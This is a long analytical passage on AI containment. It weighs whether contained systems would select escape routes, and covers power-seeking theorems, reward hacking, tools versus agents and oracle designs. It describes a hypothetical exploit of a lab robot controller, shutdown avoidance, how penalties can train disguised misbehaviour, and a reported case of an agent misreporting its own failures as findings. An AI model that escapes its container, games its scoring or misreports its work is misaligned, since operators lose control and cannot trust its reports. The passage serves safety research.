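Only a minority of the systems' results were counterexamples, which a fast computer can sometimes find by checking one case after another. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share for a collection that OpenAI released in October, in which 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples and most of the others were general proofs.

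Mathematicians did not anticipate these results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought one of them was "complete science fiction". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers" and expected mathematicians who understood them to use them in many new ways.

Other evidence from the same months points the other way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. A system that stops at its first idea is hardly searching, so this finding is directly relevant to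 premise 3.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of misused feedback from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent making the same kind of mistake inside a container might conclude that a route was closed when it had only mistyped the command.

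*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test of agents on two research questions from unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two questions are a very small sample, though the outcome agrees with what Epoch found.

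The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A mathematical proof is hard to find but comparatively easy to check, so a system can try many approaches and discard those that fail. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, and its failures on the rest did no harm. There is no such check for choosing a good research question or designing a clear chart. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of the same test, notes that in many evaluations, agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

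Many technical escape routes resemble mathematics in this respect, because an agent can find out at once whether a connection to the outside opens. The main difference is that testing a connection may set off an alarm. Persuading the two chemists is more like the open-ended work that the models did badly, because the system gets little information about whether it is succeeding until the chemists decide.

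The mathematical results also came from systems that people had asked to solve a stated problem, so they show what a search can find when someone gives it a target. Premise 5 covers whether anything would lead a contained system to search for a way out of its container.

A system can surprise people even when it reuses old ideas. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians whose reactions Proofs and Prompts collected, has a favorite technique that replaces a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He had not thought of using it on two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart", and he was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to both.

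An escape route can be even less original, since it only has to be something the designers of one container did not consider. A language model that has read thousands of reports of security flaws could try a twenty-year-old trick on the robot's controller. The trick would surprise the drug company if nobody there had read about it, or if somebody had but assumed it did not apply to laboratory robots.

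## Why a system would choose an output that leads outside

A language model could recognize that a twenty-year-old trick works on the robot's controller and never use it. Premise 5 is that something in the system's goals or training selects an output that leads outside. It is easy to grant this by accident, because "the system knows a way out" can mean several different things. For the odd string to reach the controller through the drug system's search, four things have to be true:

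- The system contains the information that the route exists. For example, its data include old recipes and what the controller did with each.
- It represents the route, so its world model predicts that the controller will run the string as a command.
- It scores the route highly, because a list with the string gets a better score than a list without it.
- It takes the route and puts the string in the weekly list.

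Each of these can be true without the next. A huge table of actions can contain information about a flaw without computing any prediction from it. A system that ranks lists purely by predicted binding can represent the flaw without scoring a list higher for exploiting it. The top-scoring list may never be sent if the software discards recipes with unusual characters or the system has a rule against using such flaws. World models and search mostly concern the information and the representation, while Premise 5 concerns the score and the action.

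### A high score is enough

A system may search only for outputs that score well and still find a way out, if leaving its container is one way to score. The phrase "searches for escape routes" suggests a wish to escape, which the argument doesn't require. Similarly, a chess program searches for moves with high scores, not for ways to lose its queen, but sometimes the best move gives up the queen.

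*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the LessWrong user Veedrac, gives an extreme example of this idea. It describes a text-prediction model with no wants, no memory between answers and no ability to plan for more than a few seconds. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a few lines of code that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run all the programs.

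That code is a crude agent, although nothing in the model was aiming to become one. The model had learned to give good answers, and it predicted that such a program might work. Veedrac imagines that if the user ran the code, it might crash, order far too many paperclips, or grow into a swarm of programs that improve each other without limit. In what the essay calls the true ending, the user reads the code and doesn't run it. The route out is therefore the approved output channel, together with a person who acts on what comes through it.

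In the LessWrong comments, one reader wrote that the essay read more like a story than an argument, and that it was wrong to treat skill at optimizing as separate from agency, because an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does produce its steps one at a time, but that thinking of a good next action is still different from carrying it out. Another commenter pointed out that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. For example, the length of a piece of wood, measured to the nearest atom, is only a number on paper. Veedrac agreed about the example but thought it was safe because the domain is so narrow.

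A more serious weakness for premise 5 is that the essay assumes the high score. Veedrac grants that nothing in training pushed the model towards answers so much better than those it had learned from, and calls it "pure coincidence" that a self-improving agent is such a good answer. But a model that has learned to give answers people approve of is unlikely to go beyond the online shops. The story shows how a system could select a way out without wanting anything, but not that a real system's score would favor one.

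### Fetching the coffee

*Instrumental convergence* is a general reason to expect that outputs leading outside will score highly for agents that pursue a goal over many steps. It is the idea, argued by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates, which include staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and gaining resources and information. A network connection would help a contained agent with several of these, since it could provide more computing power, more data and a place to keep a copy.

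In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, rejected this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence helps a system reach goals but does not give it any. Female orangutans, for example, are very intelligent but do not seek dominance. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection, and AI systems did not.

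The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered them in an online discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Under the best policy, the robot presses the button, although nobody gave it any instincts.

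LeCun replied that the motive disappears once the coffee arrives. He said that only a very foolish designer would leave out "safeguard terms in the objective", and that designers could add new terms when something unforeseen went wrong. Zador added that attacking people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because it is risky unless the robot is all-powerful.

Russell's toy problem shows that escape does not require a built-in drive. But his opponents were mostly making a claim about designers, which the toy problem can't refute. The best evidence in the debate was LeCun's remark that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. It equally shows that they can correct the objective, as LeCun said they would. But they can do this only while they still control the system, and an escape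 might end that control.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador differed from Russell partly in how much assurance they wanted. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance that people can get the objectives right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. On that reading, LeCun could be right about nearly every system without refuting the argument about containment, whose conclusion is only that containment is not assured.

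### One final state inside and three outside

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned instrumental convergence into a theorem. Its basic idea is to count goals.

Suppose an agent can end up in any of four final states, where it will stay. One is inside the container, and three are outside: a copy on a rented server, control of the laboratory's other machines, and access to the company's email. A goal gives each state a reward, and the agent goes wherever the reward is highest. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. The inside state gets the 10 in six of these and an outside state gets it in the other 18, so the agent leaves under three quarters of the goals.

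The result is the same for any other four different numbers. It holds even for a goal that someone wrote to keep the agent inside, with a reward of 10 for the inside state and zero for the rest, because three of the four states where the 10 could be placed are outside.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. If one set of final states contains a relabeled copy of another, at least as many ways of assigning rewards favor the larger set as favor the smaller. An agent that has been shut down can reach only one final state, so most ways of assigning rewards favor avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues define *power* as how well an agent in a given state can do, on average, across many goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one final state gets 0.5 on average, while one that can choose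 among three gets 0.75.

The theorem assumes a far-sighted agent. An agent that is scored only on its next state gains nothing from later options. The drug system is close to this if its training scores each weekly list only on that week's results. More options also don't always justify a detour, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of goals.

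The figure of three quarters depends heavily on what counts as a separate state. If everything outside counts as one state, the figure falls to a half. If the inside contains 97 different finished molecules and the outside has three states, it falls to 3 percent. A more robust argument doesn't depend on counting states. If an agent can leave without penalty and still do everything it could do inside, leaving is at least as good as staying for every possible goal.

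But leaving usually carries risk, as Zador points out. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *q* and a failed attempt gets no reward. With one state inside, three outside and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attempt is the better choice for a share of goals equal to 0.75 × *q*. That share is 37.5 percent when *q* is 0.5, and it reaches half only when *q* is two-thirds. Alarms and automatic shutdown therefore close routes and also weaken premise 5, at least for an agent that predicts they will work.

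### Trained goals are not random draws

The main objection is that nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that results which assume almost nothing about the designers show at most that designers should use some judgment.

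Thorstad also separates two claims that Bostrom conflated: that something would help an agent reach its goals, and that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A system that has learned several goals could likewise represent a way out and its usefulness for one goal, but not take it because of another.

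Much of Thorstad's criticism targets a bigger claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He reasonably objects that a theorem about avoiding shutdown does not establish this. Premise 5 doesn't depend on that claim, since copying a file to the wrong server would already be an escape. But the objection about designers applies fully to premise 5.

Tarsney defends treating an agent's final goals as random when we know nothing about them, because we then have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. An agent with a real chance of near-absolute power is easier to predict. Operators of a container usually know a good deal about what they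 trained a system to do, so the assumption of total ignorance doesn't fit them well.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) argues that training rules out many goals but leaves every goal that would have produced the same behavior during training. In the game CoinRun, experimenters trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fitted the training equally well. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

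The paper then considers an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose that carrying on lets it reach three states that it can revisit as often as it likes. For any goal that fits the training and favors shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the three states gives a new goal that favors carrying on. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the agent never reached shutdown or any of the three states in training. Each goal that favors shutdown therefore has three partners that don't, so at least three quarters of the goals that fit the training favor carrying on. With *n* such states, the share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1).

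The proof does not apply directly to containers, because it assumes that both alternatives are new. A system has usually been trained in something very like its container, so training has already fixed how much reward it expects there. Suppose that staying inside is worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rewards outside are random. With three states outside, the chance that at least one is better is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. With a hundred, it is over 99.99 percent. Good training inside the container therefore gives little protection if the goal is arbitrary everywhere else.

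The two sides disagree about whether the system's goal is arbitrary outside the situations it was trained on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random among the remaining goals, and they list this among the assumptions they would like others to examine. CoinRun suggests that the pick is not random, because the agent learned "run to the end", a simple rule that had worked in every level, rather than one of the countless stranger goals that also fitted. If a system has learned a rule such as "leave alone any machine I have no permission to use", the rule lowers the value of all hundred outside states together, so their number no longer matters. Their number matters a great deal if the system has instead learned "do whatever finishes the task". An operator therefore needs to know which rules the training actually rewards.

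### When training rewards gaming the score

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. It supports premise 5 better than random goals do, because it gives a definite reason why training would favor an unwanted output.

Suppose each round of training changes the frequency of each kind of output in proportion to its average score. The drug system's honest lists score 0.1 on average, while a list with the odd string alters the recorded results and scores 1. If one list in a million contains the string at first, the odds of a list containing it grow tenfold each round, and after six rounds half of all lists contain it. Real training is messier, but the same logic applies. However, training cannot reward an output that never occurs. If the system produces only 10,000 lists during training, there is a 99 percent chance at that initial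 rate that none contains the string. A system with a good model of the controller may produce the string far more often than one time in a million, so the earlier premises make this one more likely.

The theorem provers that learned to get false proofs past their checkers are an example of this. Training favored those proofs because they scored well, and the provers had no wish for freedom. The known cases don't show how often this happens.

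There is also some evidence about agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), in a revised version, cites a 2023 experiment with language models playing text games. The models fine-tuned to maximize the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. This result may reflect the games as much as the models, since a game can reward seizing power, but premise 5 doesn't depend on which is responsible.

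*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalizing bad behavior whenever somebody sees it could reward more discreet versions of the same behavior. Suppose inspectors catch a crude form of the string nine times in ten and a disguised form one time in ten, and a list they catch scores zero. The crude form now averages 0.1, no better than an honest list, but the disguised form averages 0.9. Training then favors the disguised form and removes most of what the inspectors can see. Penalties work much better if the inspectors catch nearly everything, or if the system has not yet produced a disguised form.

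### Evidence that a system rejects the routes it finds

*Alignment* means giving a system goals that match what its operators want. An aligned system could satisfy the first four premises and still be safe to run. It would model the controller, find the string and predict that it works, but choose not to output it. Premise 5 would then fail, and the system would stay contained even though routes out existed.

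LeCun's safeguard terms are one way to aim for this. Thorstad suggests a specific kind, in which the system estimates the probability that people would find an act acceptable and multiplies the act's value by that probability or its square. Thorstad has morally catastrophic acts in mind, but the same method could cover escapes. Suppose an ordinary plan is worth 1 and a plan that uses an escape route is worth 10. If the system estimates a 5 percent chance that its operators would accept the route, the escape plan's value falls to 0.5 and the system chooses the ordinary plan. If it wrongly estimates 20 percent, the escape plan is worth 2 and the system chooses it. Squaring the probability reduces that value to 0.4, so the system chooses the ordinary plan again.

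A roughly correct estimate is enough for any one route, but a search through many routes will tend to find the one where the estimate is most wrong, just as a search through molecules tends to find those whose binding a model overestimates. If a system rejects each route with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of rejecting all of a thousand routes. A rule that rejects routes for a reason they all share would do better, because its errors would not be independent.

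To show that a system reliably rejects the escape routes it finds, operators first have to rule out that it failed to notice them. They could plant a flaw in a copy of the container and give the system permission to use it in half of the runs. If the system uses the flaw only when it has permission, it must represent the flaw. The flaw also has to be tempting, for instance because the task is very hard without it. Asking the system whether it should use the flaw is not enough, because models have done things they had judged harmful.

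The number of runs also limits how confident operators can be. If a system does not use the flaw in 3,000 independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that it would use such a flaw less than about once in a thousand chances. An agent that meets 10,000 such chances in a year could still take about ten of them. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, operators would need about three million runs in which the system never used the flaw.

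These figures apply to real use only if the runs resemble it. Current language models can often tell a test from real use when asked, so good behavior in a test may not continue outside it. Operators could build the runs from records of real sessions and check whether the system behaves worse when it shows no sign of suspecting a test.

The planted flaws are also limited to ones that somebody thought of. Operators can partly correct for this by training the system on some kinds of flaw and testing it on very different ones. If it rejects those too, it has probably learned something more general than a list of the flaws used in training.

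Evidence from inside the network could also help. Experimenters changed Othello-GPT's moves by editing its internal representation of the board, and operators might similarly remove whatever in the system represents "my operators have not allowed this". If the system then uses the planted flaw, that representation was the reason it had refused. Operators could then check whether the same representation is active when the system comes across a route that nobody planted.

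## Whether the argument holds for tools and question-answering systems

The drug system prints a list, and two chemists decide what to do with it. A system that only makes suggestions might seem to have no use for a way out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something along these lines in his May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI agents with harmful goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the proposal.

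Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. In Karnofsky's view, the program as a whole doesn't maximize any single quantity, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize a chosen quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives. The summary can include whether more data would improve the answer, and people decide whether to collect it. He thought that practically all software could already run as a tool and that people should expect the same of advanced AI.

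Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had argued about the idea by email a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was sympathetic to the institute. In one email, Karnofsky wrote the tool out as a short program:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from the fixed data.
3. Score each predicted outcome and keep the best action so far.
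4. Report the best action.

Replacing "report" with "execute" makes the program an agent. The other lines already contain a world model and a search over it, so premises 1 and 3 apply to the tool as much as to the agent.

Tallinn replied that the replacement is too easy, because a trivial "master" program could repeatedly query the tool for the best next action and carry out each answer. In his example, the program requests the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, but he saw this as a danger from greedy or malicious people that calls for security measures against them. However, the drug company might also write a master program without any ill intent, to save its chemists' time.

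### What remains inside the tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered that Karnofsky had not explained the hardest parts of his program. The tool has to work out what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find good actions without checking them all, and explain its choice. An agent needs the first three abilities too, so most of what can go wrong inside an agent can also go wrong inside a tool.

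Google Maps does not check every route, and programs for harder problems have to rely even more on shortcuts, so their results depend on the shortcuts as well as on the request. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube, where it took about thirty years of research to produce a program that can solve any position in at most 20 moves. A tool that went beyond such results would have to do original research and write its own software, which is much more than scoring routes.

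A tool's explanation is a particular problem because the user relies on it. A full explanation of why Deep Blue moved a pawn would be a tree of billions of positions. A tool might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and Yudkowsky pointed out that people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as the tool predicted. This check has become easier since 2012, because chemists can run the sequence through a structure predictor such as AlphaFold, but a predicted shape does not show everything the protein will do in a patient.

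Rewarding the tool for good explanations creates new problems. If the score depends on how good the final outcome is, a false explanation that leads the user to a good outcome scores well. If it depends on how happy the user is, the tool may recommend drugs. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, concluded that summarizing well is nearly the whole problem. The best plan for an ambitious goal might be a long series of commands to type, and users would have to trust the tool's summary of what those commands do. They could not train the tool by picking the best of several summaries, because they would not know what was being summarized.

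Readers on LessWrong objected that Yudkowsky had answered a narrower question than the one Karnofsky asked. They said his reply covers tools that do original research, but Google Maps is a tool that does none. One reader added that automated theorem provers had found results that people had not, apparently without doing humanlike research or rewriting their own code.

The objection is correct about Google Maps, whose model covers roads and traffic but not its own servers. Premise 2 fails for such a tool for the same reason it fails for a chess engine. But the objection does not help a company that wants the tool for open-ended research, where Karnofsky hoped it would be "extraordinarily useful". Tallinn had argued that the tool is either a narrow system, which is safe because it lacks some crucial ability, or an oracle, which seems safe only because people picture it doing a narrow job.

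### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even Google Maps changes the world it describes. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that so many drivers follow the app's directions that they alter the traffic. This can slow everyone's journey, even if each driver gets the route that looks fastest.

A forecast can cause the event it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected question-answering system that predicts a company's bankruptcy. Investors lose confidence because of the prediction, and the company goes bankrupt as a result.

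Suppose the system publishes the probability that a bank will collapse this month. If the forecast is below 50 percent, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 10 percent. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance rises to 98 percent. The system's score is the square of the gap between its forecast and the outcome (1 for a collapse and 0 for survival), so a lower score is better.

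| Published forecast | Chance of collapse after publication | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 60% | 98% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 98% | 0.05 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.02 |

Two of these forecasts, 10 percent and 98 percent, are exactly right once published. Their expected errors are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. A nearly certain collapse is easier to predict than one with a 10 percent chance, so a system that chooses its forecasts to minimize error will publish the 98 percent forecast, without lying or having any goal involving banks.

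The forecast the system settles on depends on how it searches. If it starts at 10 percent and improves only by small adjustments, it will stay there, because every forecast between 10 and about 71 percent has a larger error. A system that compares all possible forecasts, using a model of how depositors react, will immediately find the better score at 98 percent. This is an example of premise 3 in a system whose only output is a number.

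### When influencing the world pays

The bank example depends on how the system is scored. Everitt and colleagues provide a way to see this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, linking the system's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world. The system has an *intervention incentive* on part of the world if controlling that part could increase its expected reward.

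For a single decision, they prove a simple test that starts by removing any arrow that carries useless information to the decision. An intervention incentive on some part of the world is then possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward.

The reward of an ordinary question-answering system depends on whether its answer matches the world, so the diagram has an arrow from the world to the reward, and an incentive to influence the world is possible. Because people read the answer, another arrow runs from the answer to the world, which gives the system a means of influence. A chain of arrows shows only that influencing the world might increase the reward, and a trained system may never learn this. The absence of a chain is stronger evidence because it rules out the incentive, as long as the diagram is correct.

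The drug system can have either kind of diagram. If its training only compares predictions with old test results, nothing the chemists do changes its score, so it has no incentive to influence them. If its score comes from the recorded results of its own suggestions, its list affects the score through the chemists, the robot and the records. Anything along that path that raises the recorded results, including the odd string, then raises the system's score.

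Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, proposed in 2017, is a question-answering system that never has both the incentive and the means to influence the world through its answers at the same time. After each question, the operators toss a biased coin. On heads, they read the answer but set the reward to zero whatever happens, so the system has no incentive to influence the world. On tails, nobody reads the answer, so the system can't use it to influence the world. A machine later compares the answer with the truth and assigns a reward.

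In the bank example, if nobody reads a forecast of 98 percent, the chance of collapse stays at 10 percent and the forecast's expected squared error is 0.86. The best forecast is therefore 10 percent whenever the score counts. The system gets no information about how the coin fell, so it has no basis for answering differently when people do read the forecast.

This works for questions whose answers become known in time anyway, such as whether a bank fails or what a share costs next week. It doesn't work for the drug company, because nobody can find out whether a new molecule works without making it, which means acting on the answer. The machine that compares the answers also has to read them, so if it has a flaw like the one in the robot's controller, an answer that no person reads can still affect the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that such diagrams only approximate reality. They cite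 a 2014 demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, a possibility that no ordinary diagram of the game would include.

### Advice that people may refuse

Unlike a forecaster, which can influence the world by accident, an adviser is supposed to influence it. Armstrong worried that a tool's plans would have to be seductive. People can abandon a plan they come to dislike, and an abandoned plan achieves nothing. A tool that ranks plans by what they achieve will therefore give the highest rank to those that people never want to abandon, or don't want to abandon until it is too late. Some readers replied that this follows only if the ranking takes people's reactions into account.

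Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, develops a similar distinction. An adviser can be optimized for the results it produces, or for the results its advice would produce *if people followed it*. Suppose the drug system has one list worth 10 points if the chemists use it and another worth 6. The chemists have a 10 percent chance of approving the better list, because it looks strange, and a 90 percent chance of approving the ordinary one. If the lists are scored by actual results, the strange list has an expected score of 1 and the ordinary one 5.4. A misleading description that raised the strange list's chance of approval to 90 percent would raise its expected score to 9. If the score instead assumes that the chemists use the list, the strange list scores 10 however they react, so a misleading description gains nothing.

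Drexler's method removes the incentive to manipulate the chemists, but not the incentive to exploit what happens after they approve. If the odd string raises the recorded results, a list that contains it scores highly on the assumption that the chemists use it. Drexler notes that avoiding perverse ways of meeting the stated objective depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. He also warns that competition between developers for users may undermine the method, because the most appealing advice may win and will often be harmful.

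This is part of a proposal to provide advanced AI as many separate services, each with a bounded task. To design an engine, for example, one component would talk to the engineers, another would turn their requests into technical specifications, and a third would generate, simulate and score designs. Developing new services would itself be a service. No component would have the task of improving itself or of optimizing the state of the world. Drexler thinks a component can safely know a great deal about the world if its task is bounded. The proposal therefore relies mainly on premise 5 failing, not premise 2.

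Drexler argues that anything a component does outside its task reduces efficiency, so development will tend to eliminate it. This argument is good against a component that wastes computing time on plans of its own but weak against reward hacking, because a prover that gets a false proof past its checker does less work and scores higher. He himself writes that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior in systems of services need further study.

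### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and try to design a system with no goals. They argue that an AI system is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but limits its actions to stating probabilities. Its world model produces theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses these theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

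They accept that this is a kind of oracle and that its answers would affect the world through the people who use them. They also recognize the problem in the bank example, where a system that only tries to be accurate may be able to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. They propose several defenses.

- **Fixed data.** Training changes only the system's internal numbers, to fit a fixed set of data. Nothing the system causes in the world can improve its score, so in the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues there is no chain from the world to the reward.
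- **One right answer.** Each question should have a single correct probability. The question about the bank has two if the system publishes its answer, but only one, 10 percent, if the question stipulates that the answer has no effect on the world.
- **No memory.** The system starts afresh with each question, so it cannot pursue a plan from one question to the next.
- **A preference for short theories.** A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down, and each extra bit halves its initial probability. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable.

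A question that assumes its answer will have no effect can create another problem. If the system considers a question's assumption impossible, the correct probability is zero divided by zero, so no answer is better than any other. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could then choose answers that influence events, so they would reject questions whose assumptions are contradictory or extremely improbable.

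An answer that assumes nobody will read it may also mislead the people who do. Suppose the bank is weaker than before and has a 60 percent chance of collapse if nobody hears the forecast. Publishing the 60 percent figure then sets off the panic and raises the chance to 98 percent. To catch such cases, Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system estimate whether releasing the answer could cause harm.

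These defenses work better for forecasts and explanations than for inventions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the system for plans of action could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a reward, and that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers, as in Tallinn's master program. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but stress that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

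The guarantee of a single right answer also holds only for perfect training. A real network would only approximate that answer, and as of 2025 researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. If the design works, premise 5 fails because the training never rewards an effect on the world. It is an open empirical question whether a large network trained this way would stay free of goals.

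### Whether tools remain tools

Karnofsky's tools differ from agents only in the last step of the program. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, instead defines tool AI by degree. A system is a tool unless it combines all three of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. An auction bot that bids by itself is a tool because it can do little else, and a very capable general oracle is a tool if it remains passive. Aguirre adds that tools, like chainsaws, are not necessarily safe, and that systems with two of the three properties need a lot of work to manage.

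He also concedes that the properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For systems with some autonomy, he wants guarantees that include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields.

Gwern doubts that tools will last, mainly for economic reasons. People want directions only as a way to reach their destination. People are also increasingly the slowest step in a process, which limits how fast it can run. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs team up, the people at first chose most of the moves,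 then picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

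This proves less about containment than it seems to. Many of the choices Gwern lists, such as which part of an input to concentrate on, take place inside the computer and give the system no new access to the world. Choosing experiments does give it new access, but the drug system already chooses them through its weekly list, with the chemists' approval. Operators also need to know that an agent will limit itself to answering, and its ability to do so gives them little assurance.

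The economic argument is stronger, but how strong depends on the job. If an agent's commands take one second each and a person takes 20 seconds to approve each one, removing the person makes the work 21 times faster. If the two chemists spend two hours on a list that the robot then needs a week to test, removing them saves about 1 percent of the time. Drexler similarly distinguishes tactical decisions, where speed can be decisive, from strategic ones, where people have time to think. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, because a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options to them.

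Judging by the products of 2026, Gwern was mostly right. AI companies now sell personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on the user's behalf. Having the user approve every click would defeat their purpose. Many agents are also built much as Tallinn described, with a language model that proposes an action and a simple program that carries it out and prompts the model for the next one.

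But these products do not show that every tool becomes an agent, because they do errands, where speed and convenience matter and most mistakes do little harm. The same companies still sell systems that only answer questions, and a drug company has legal as well as practical reasons to keep its chemists. "It only gives advice" describes how people use a system now, so anyone who relies on that for containment has to make sure that nobody adds the loop later.

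### Inventions as a channel

Even if nobody adds the loop and the chemists stay, the company still makes the molecules and eventually gives some of them to patients. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have argued that a useful invention is itself a way for a system to influence the world, because the invention has effects after people build it. Reading the design carefully helps only as far as the readers can predict those effects.

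The channel can also carry a lot of information. A "yes" or "no" carries one bit, while a protein of 300 amino acids, each one of the usual 20 types, can carry up to about 1,300. The company cannot reduce this to a few bits without giving up most of what it wants from the system. It can test a protein in a dish and then in animals before giving it to patients. This will catch many bad designs, but only those whose harmful effects appear under the test conditions.

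A proof is much safer to use than a protein because people can check it without building anything. One reader of Armstrong's post proposed an oracle that receives only axioms and a statement to prove, has no information about the outside world except its own code and an idealized computer, and returns to its initial state after each problem. Another reader replied that such a system would not change the world, and that it would become more useful and more dangerous as people gave it facts about physics and then about the Earth. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that the second reader underestimated the value of pure mathematics, but restricting an oracle's information does limit its uses, since a drug company cannot use one that has no information about proteins.

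That this channel exists does not show that anything harmful will come through it. A harmless molecule and a harmful one would use the same channel, and the argument needs premise 5 to explain why a system would choose the harmful one. But when a system produces an invention, operators can't easily rely on premise 4 being false. Even if they block every route except the approved one, they still have to judge what comes through it.

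### Which premise fails for which tool

Calling a system a tool does not settle whether the argument applies to it. The table gives a verdict for each kind.

| Kind of tool | Premise that fails | What this depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route planner or similar narrow tool | 2 (reach) | The task and data give it no reason to model its container or operators |
| Forecaster that learns only from fixed data or unread answers | 5 (selection) | Its answers cannot affect its score, even through a flaw in the scoring machine |
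| Forecaster scored on published answers | None | It can gain from self-fulfilling forecasts |
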